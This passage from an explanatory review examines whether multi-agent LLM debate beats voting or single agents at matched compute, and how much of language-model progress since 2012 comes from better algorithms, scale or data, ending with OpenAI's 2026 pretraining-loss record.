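| Vote over five answers | 76.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.1 points lower than the vote. The vote uses the answers that the five agents give before they read each other's, so on average the discussion made the result worse. Debate averaged 71.5 with two rounds of discussion after the first answers, as in the table, and 69.1 with five rounds.

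Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations and tied in one. About half of its average deficit comes from one result, arithmetic with the Qwen model, where debate scored 76 and the vote scored 99. The evidence that debate adds nothing over voting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Debate also showed no benefit over voting with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics problems, debate raised that model's score from 75.7 to 94.0, and the vote reached 94.3.

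Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats every answer it reads as a vote for that option and adds it to its own belief. If 60% of the agents' answers are right, then on average 60% of what an agent reads is right, and its chance of being right stays at 60%. The measured accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. But the agents come to agree, which removes the benefit of voting. A majority vote of five independent agents with 60% accuracy is right 68% of the time, while a vote of five agents that have all copied one another is right only 60% of the time.

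This model ignores that a real agent also reads its peers' reasoning and might recognize a sound solution. To test how much a push toward the correct answer could help, Choi and colleagues had each agent adopt the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability. That raised the Qwen model's average to 76.3, still slightly below the plain vote.

### How many samples cost as much as a debate

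The vote in this comparison had five samples, but the debate cost far more than five. To find the matching number, count tokens. Suppose one sample takes a prompt of c tokens and a completion of ℓ tokens. A debate makes KT calls, each of which costs at least c + ℓ. From the second round on, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens, which happens T − 1 times. The total is

KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

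Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that cost as much as the debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

Here r is the completion's share of one call's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. T includes the first answers as a round, but Choi and colleagues count only the rounds of discussion, so the debate in the table has T = 3. At r = 0.5 it would use as many tokens as 35 samples, seven times as many as the vote that beat it.

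The number of samples that matches a debate's computation depends on the details of the system. If agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, the same three-round debate takes as much computation as about 52 samples. The share r also has to come from logged token counts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate with K = 5 and T = 3 took as much computation as 22 samples, which implies that r was a little under 0.2.

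Matching tokens is also different from matching cost. If an output token cost five times as much as an input token, the 20-sample debate would cost only as much as about 13 samples, because many of the debate's extra tokens are input tokens.

### Which baseline can settle the question

An exact match is often unnecessary. PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, sets out which unequal comparisons are still informative:

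- If a baseline without communication uses no more computation than the multi-agent system and does at least as well, it rules out a gain from communication.
- If the baseline uses at least as much computation and loses, the result supports a gain over that particular baseline.
- If a cheaper baseline loses or a more expensive one wins, the result is undecided.

The reasoning is similar to that for unequal tuning budgets. By this reasoning, Choi and colleagues' vote rules out a gain from debate in the eight combinations where the vote won or tied. The six combinations where debate won remain undecided, because a vote over 35 samples might have done better than a vote over five.

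Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those its gain disappeared or reversed against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 gains had been larger than the noise, so most were weak evidence even against the single answer.

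On average, the multi-agent systems were 3.2 points behind a single answer and 5.1 points behind sampled baselines. These averages do not describe the whole literature, because six of the nine studies are skeptical audits and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Developers' own papers tend to report better results. For one system in the audit, the developers' results gave an average gain of 8.9 points over their own baselines, whereas a later study of the same method found a loss of 2.4 points.

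Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8 | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 58.1 | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 56.7 | 19,571 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 55.0 | 19,144 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8 | 13,409 |

In the mixture-of-agents method, some agents write new answers based on the first ones and a last agent combines them. Debate scored 15.9 points higher than a single answer but 1.5 points lower than the vote, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 higher. Debate may therefore still have a small benefit over the vote, though the vote used less computation. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with text about unrelated questions, debate lost only 1.7 points, so little of its gain came from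 what the agents told each other. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Equal thinking budgets

A single agent can also use extra computation to reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (April 2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each system the same total budget of thinking tokens. These are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

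They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3-30B, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions that require combining several facts, taken from the FRAMES benchmark and the four-step questions of MuSiQue. Another model judged the answers. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The other designs divide the question into parallel subtasks, give agents different roles such as solver and skeptic, hold a debate between two agents, or let a judge choose among independent answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

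| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

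A single agent had the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens upward. Its lead over the best multi-agent design peaked at 3.0 points with 1,000 tokens and shrank to 0.3 with 10,000. At 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debate led by 8 points. Nearly all of that lead came from the Gemini models, and Tran and Kiela found that the requested budget poorly controls how much thinking those models actually do.

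The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped early. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 480 to 570 in the sequential design. The single agent's ties and wins are therefore stronger evidence than they would be at equal token use, but its losses are inconclusive because they may come from using fewer tokens. On MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 against the single agent's 41.9, but a prompt that asked the single agent to analyze the question more thoroughly raised its score to 45.5.

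Tran and Kiela support their results with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. If the agents produce M from C alone, the data processing inequality of information theory gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M.

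The argument assumes that no agent has a source of its own, such as a document or a search tool, and that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees, which no current model does. A model's written reasoning also adds no information to the question, but it improves accuracy because a model with limited abilities gets more out of the same text when it computes for longer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for debate and points out that it does not determine whether debate or self-consistency does better at equal tokens, so that comparison has to be made by experiment.

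The experiments do not fully agree on whether debate beats a single agent. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one Qwen agent with a tenfold output limit scored 66.7% on hard multiple-choice questions using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The single agent also had a different prompt, which asked it to work carefully and check its answer. Contrary to Tran and Kiela's result, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that debate beat one agent with a longer chain of reasoning when both generated the same number of tokens. This comparison favors debate because it does not count the tokens agents read in each other's messages. Even so, self-consistency did at least as well as debate in that study.

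### Tasks that agents can divide

All of these tests gave every agent the same question and information. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues studied tasks that require many steps and tool use. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Because one model was withdrawn partway through, the revised paper covers 260 configurations. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, a team whose agents never communicate, and a team with a coordinator. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

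| Benchmark | One agent | No communication | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |

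The results range from a relative gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent to a loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft, with an average loss of 0.3% over all teams and benchmarks. The records of individual runs suggest why the results vary so much. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulation and news while a second reads company filings and a third examines operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the material and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work.

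On Finance Agent, agents that never communicated accounted for about 20 points of the 28-point gain, so the coordinator added about 8.

Kim and colleagues also matched computation only loosely. They gave both sides the same maximum number of steps and describe the reasoning tokens as matched, but the teams took 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent and, judging by the paper's figures for success per token, used about 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens. By PACE's rule, the teams' losses on PlanCraft are convincing, because the single agent won with less computation. Some of the teams' gain on Finance Agent may come from the extra searching, and the researchers did not test a single agent that took as many turns.

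Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of 16 further cases, from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but it is far from exact in either direction. On Workbench, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a team whose agents held discussions reached 66.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a team with a coordinator did worse than a weak single agent.

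The statistical support for the threshold is thin. It depends on a regression term for how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and that term was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The two validation benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, with a typical margin of error of 20 points. With so few tasks, a single agent that scores high by luck will tend to look better than its team, which produces some of the same pattern. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and do not claim that it is universal.

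### Split evidence and damaged text

Communication can add information when each agent holds evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. When debate and voting used nearly equal numbers of tokens, debate chose correctly on 18.2% of the 200 items and voting did so on 1.0%.

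That gain over voting is large, but random guessing would have scored 25%. The agents shared all of their private evidence on only 6% of the items. One agent that saw all ten criteria scored 92.5% with a single answer of 777 tokens. A single agent is clearly better when it can see all the evidence. Debate may be worth the extra computation when privacy rules or the volume of evidence prevent one agent from seeing it all, though this experiment used a single small model.

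A team may also help when a single agent cannot use its input text well. Tran and Kiela damaged the input to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, keeping the budget at 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead of the sequential team when 30% of the input tokens were replaced by random ones, but the team was clearly better when 70% were replaced. Replacing tokens with a blank marker gave a similar but weaker result. When they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long document, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

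A team may also gain from an outside check, such as a program that tests code and rejects bad revisions. The baseline then needs the same check. One gain in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, came from a comparison where the two sides did not have the same tools.

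## Whether gains hold at larger scale, and how much of a decade's progress they explain

A matched comparison measures a gain at one amount of training computation, but developers often want to use the method with much more. Some gains do not carry over. The speedups of newer optimizers shrank as models grew, and a normalization change that helped at 1.2 billion parameters made training break down at 3 billion. Other gains grow with scale, so a small experiment understates them. Because gains change with scale and researchers measured them at very different sizes, it is hard to work out how much of the field's progress came from better methods.

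### Why a gain can change with the amount of computation

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times less computation a new method needs to match the old method's result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function instead of a single number. For an old method A and a new method A′, the gain f(C) is the number that makes these two training runs equally good:

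A with computation C, and A′ with computation C / f(C)

One measurement of an efficiency gain is enough if the gain is the same at every computing budget. Otherwise, a claimed threefold gain holds only at the budget where it was measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10²⁰ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

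The reason lies in the shape of the loss curves. Loss usually falls with computation roughly as

loss = E + K / Cᵃ

where E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and K and a are constants that depend on the method. If ℓ is the reducible part, loss − E, a method needs (K/ℓ)^(1/a) operations to reach it. The ratio between the old method's computation and the new method's is therefore proportional to

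(1/ℓ)^(1/a_old − 1/a_new)

If the two methods have equal exponents, the ratio is the same at every loss. If the new method has the larger exponent, the ratio grows as the loss falls.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard texts, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank. They fitted formulas that relate loss to the scale of training and to progress in methods. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.83 a year.

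Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 22,000-fold. That is 14.4 halvings, which would take 9.6 years at one every 8 months, somewhat less than the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The total is also very uncertain. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months per halving, which over 9.6 years corresponds to total gains from about 9 million down to about 300. In the published version, Ho and colleagues widened the range to between 2 and 22 months, with 90% confidence, and a halving every 22 months would give a total of only about 40 over the same period.

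Even at the central estimate, increases in computation and data contributed more than better methods. A summary of the study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to more computation and data and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. These shares are Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The earlier invented example of two methods and two pretrained models used the same calculation to average 0.5 and 2 points.

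Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the records leave out part of what makes a method good, and that developers choose their budgets partly according to how good their methods are. Suppose that in one year a team with an excellent method trains on a small budget, while a team with a poor method uses 100 times as much computation and reaches the same loss. In a formula fitted to these two results, computation would appear to hardly matter. An analyst using that formula would then credit better methods for later improvements that came from larger budgets.

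Gundlach and colleagues write that correcting for this bias might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten, to a gain of about 2,000. But the formula could also underestimate the gain from better methods, by attributing some of it to computation, if the teams with the best methods also had the largest budgets. Matched experiments avoid the problem because the researchers set the budgets themselves.

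### Adding up single changes

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, tried at least three learning rates for each variant, and measured the computation each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so the models were very weak.

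| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original sinusoidal one | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward layer (SwiGLU) instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalization instead of the older layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | Under 1.05 |

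Estimates of progress often multiply gains like these. To test whether that is valid, the researchers built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency advantage for the modern version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. By the same method, the modern Transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before Transformers, but it was 7.9 times as efficient.

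Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the whole excess comes from the changes made within the Transformer. Removing one component did more harm than its share of the combined gain. Overlap like that among the document-search techniques, which corrected the same errors, would instead make removing one component look harmless, since the others would make up for its loss. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original because nothing around it fits.

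The size of the discrepancy depends on how the combined gain is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted over many model sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. The single-component gains also appear to come from individual runs, so 2.7 is probably the better figure to compare with the predicted 3.55. On that comparison, multiplying the single-component gains overstates the combined gain by about a third.

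The total is small either way. Multiplying 7.9 by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives about 76, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

### An LSTM against Transformers of growing size

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in changes that help more at larger scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of 11 sizes and fitted a rule for the best rate at every size. They started from Melis and colleagues' LSTM settings but switched off dropout, which lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

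The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the modern refinements give about the same gain at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is lower, so the Transformer's lead over it grows with scale.

| Where the researchers compared them | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 |
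| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 |
| Typical training budgets of 2017 | About 77 |

The gains measured at the two loss levels agree with the formula for the ratio. The exponent, 1/0.067 − 1/0.093, is 4.17, and (3.4/2.5)^4.17 is about 3.6, so a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 becomes about 28 at a loss of 2.5.

The gain of 77 is an extrapolation, and the gain of 29 may partly be one too. According to the published fit, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, but the largest LSTM's training run used only about 10¹⁷, by a rough estimate from the model's size and the amount of training text.

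Another team estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times for the same transition at about 10¹⁹ operations. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate of 60 times from Ho and colleagues, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's summary, in which the Transformer accounts for almost two years of progress. At a factor of 2.83 a year, two years of progress is a gain of about 8 times.

### The two changes behind most of the total

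The other change whose effect grows with scale is how developers divide training computation between a larger model and more text. This computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, ten times the computation means a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both by about the same factor.

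Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wastes if the Chinchilla formula is correct. By their formula, switching rules gives a gain of only about a factor of 1.07 at 10¹⁸ operations, but a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a large training run in 2023. They trained no models for this part, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

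They then combined everything at the 2023 budget. Because gains multiply, they compared shares on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the older rule | 352 | 72% | Extrapolated from small models |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% | Calculated from two formulas |
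| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% | Small-scale experiments, and a published estimate for mixture-of-experts |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The total is about 3,400, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 but about 81% of it on the logarithmic scale. The researchers left out their estimates for data and tokenizers because they considered them too uncertain. Including both at their upper values would raise the total to about 17,000 and lower the share of the first two changes to 74%.

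Gundlach and colleagues also compare growth rates, giving 2.1-fold a year for their own total and 2.83-fold a year for Ho and colleagues. This comparison overstates the gap because they spread their own total over 11 years. Over the same 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is 2.5-fold a year.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the largest run in the experiments, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. To test this, the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the curves to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the fitted constant K, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but the curves no longer matched the measured losses, so the narrower range is more sensible.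 That range includes both Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 and the tenfold lower figure corrected for selection, so the experiments do not show which is right.

The confidence intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001. They cover only the scatter around the fitted lines, not the possibility that the lines bend at larger sizes or that the LSTM had poor settings.

Each model stores a vector for each of 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, which uses 384 numbers per vector, these vectors account for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent part, which distinguishes an LSTM from other networks, has only about 1.2 million. Most of the computation in these runs therefore went into the vocabulary, and the measured exponent may not hold for LSTMs whose recurrent part dominates. The largest Transformer, by contrast, has more than half of its parameters in its layers.

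The training program also traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. That is a normal setting for LSTMs, but a longer span might have helped larger LSTMs more than smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues accept that thorough searches for good settings at every size might find better scaling for LSTMs. They point out that researchers long considered plain gradient descent inferior to Adam for Transformers, until later work found settings that made the gap very small.

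Kaplan and colleagues' older rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data also shows the risk of extrapolating from small models. According to studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the rule's exponents were wrong partly because the models were small and the counts left out the token vectors. Gundlach and colleagues do count the computation for the vocabulary, but their models are even smaller.

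Other research gives mixed support. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech, which is independent evidence for a difference in exponents. Several studies found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023), Tay and colleagues studied how a model's design affects its scaling. Gundlach and colleagues describe their mixture-of-experts results as noisy but showing similar scaling to ordinary models. The ranking of two models can also change over a small range of sizes, as it did for the Mamba2 hybrid and the matched Transformer.

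The direction of the LSTM result is therefore more certain than its size. The Transformer's lead grew within the measured range, but the factor of 352 depends on assuming that it kept growing at the same rate beyond it.

### Progress measured from different baselines

If a gain grows with scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 against an ordinary Transformer.

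The measured gain over the LSTM can grow without any new invention. Typical computing budgets rose 4.1-fold a year, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows roughly with the cube root of the computation, so larger budgets alone would increase the gain by about 60% a year. An estimate of annual progress may therefore include the effect of larger budgets even after researchers have tried to separate the two. For the same reason, developers with small budgets have gained much less from the same methods. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware under Moore's law.

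### Better data as a rival explanation

Most of these comparisons trained every model on the same text, which is right for comparing architectures but leaves out progress that comes from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the model recipe and the text. They trained combinations of public recipes and text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because a model's loss on a fixed text depends heavily on how similar that text is to its training text.

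At the largest budget, six years of improvements in text gave a gain of 12.0, while six years of improvements in model recipes gave 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent. Separate effects for text and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, without accounting for particular combinations of the two.

The gain of 3.7 includes the effects of optimizers, starting weights and other training choices, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.33 or 2.7 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four components. All of these gains are modest. The gain of 12.0 is four times their upper estimate for data, although it covers different years. It may also be specific to this test, because developers of the newest text collections filtered them with programs trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, and this could favor multiple-choice benchmarks.

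Patel and Han expect text quality to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text. They also argue that new architectures mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they kept training from breaking down or running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model misses that contribution, since a small model trains without trouble with or without them.

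### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Gundlach and colleagues tested no methods from after 2023. Estimates for later years are higher but measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain from 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year, but it includes training after pretraining and follows only the models that used their computation most efficiently.

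In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its own pretraining progress, which developers rarely do. It gives the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, and a value of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

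Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Under the formula for loss, the decline should slow if budgets grow at a steady rate and the methods stay the same, because each further increase in computation removes less loss than the one before. Something else must have changed, but the record does not show what.

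By definition, a method with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain lowers the loss as much as ten times the computation would. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that the old recipe would need 12 times the previous model's computation to reach. The developer may have used 12 times the computation with the old recipe, the same computation with a recipe 12 times as efficient, or four times the computation with a recipe three times as efficient. All three produce the same point on a plot of loss against date.

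Training data is another unknown. The test text is code, so a developer who trains on a larger share of code will probably lower this loss even if the model improves at nothing else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the share of code as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

The early part of the record may also look flatter than it should. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises, which would hide some progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of test code is small. The researcher Toby Ord has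 suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though the blog's author doubts it.

Another explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to use before, the loss would fall quickly for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. This fits the timing, but gw presents it as the default explanation that any alternative should have to improve on, not as established fact.

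Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. In December Anthropic published its own loss curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the release, gives examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

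Faisal also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. This suggests that better methods or data account for much of Anthropic's progress. But a single upper limit for many models does not show how much computation grew from one model to the next, and it does not cover OpenAI's runs.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training operations instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would show whether newer models reach a lower loss with the same computation, but not whether the improvement comes from the recipe or the training text. Separating better methods from larger budgets requires a matched baseline, which here is the old recipe's loss curve over a range of budgets.

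Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how a company could measure the gain from a new training recipe at two compute budgets. In the example, the company's 2025 model took 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the gain at the new budget is about 3.3-fold. The company could also train a model with the 2026 recipe using only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain at the old budget is 2.5-fold. The difference between the two gains comes from the larger budget.
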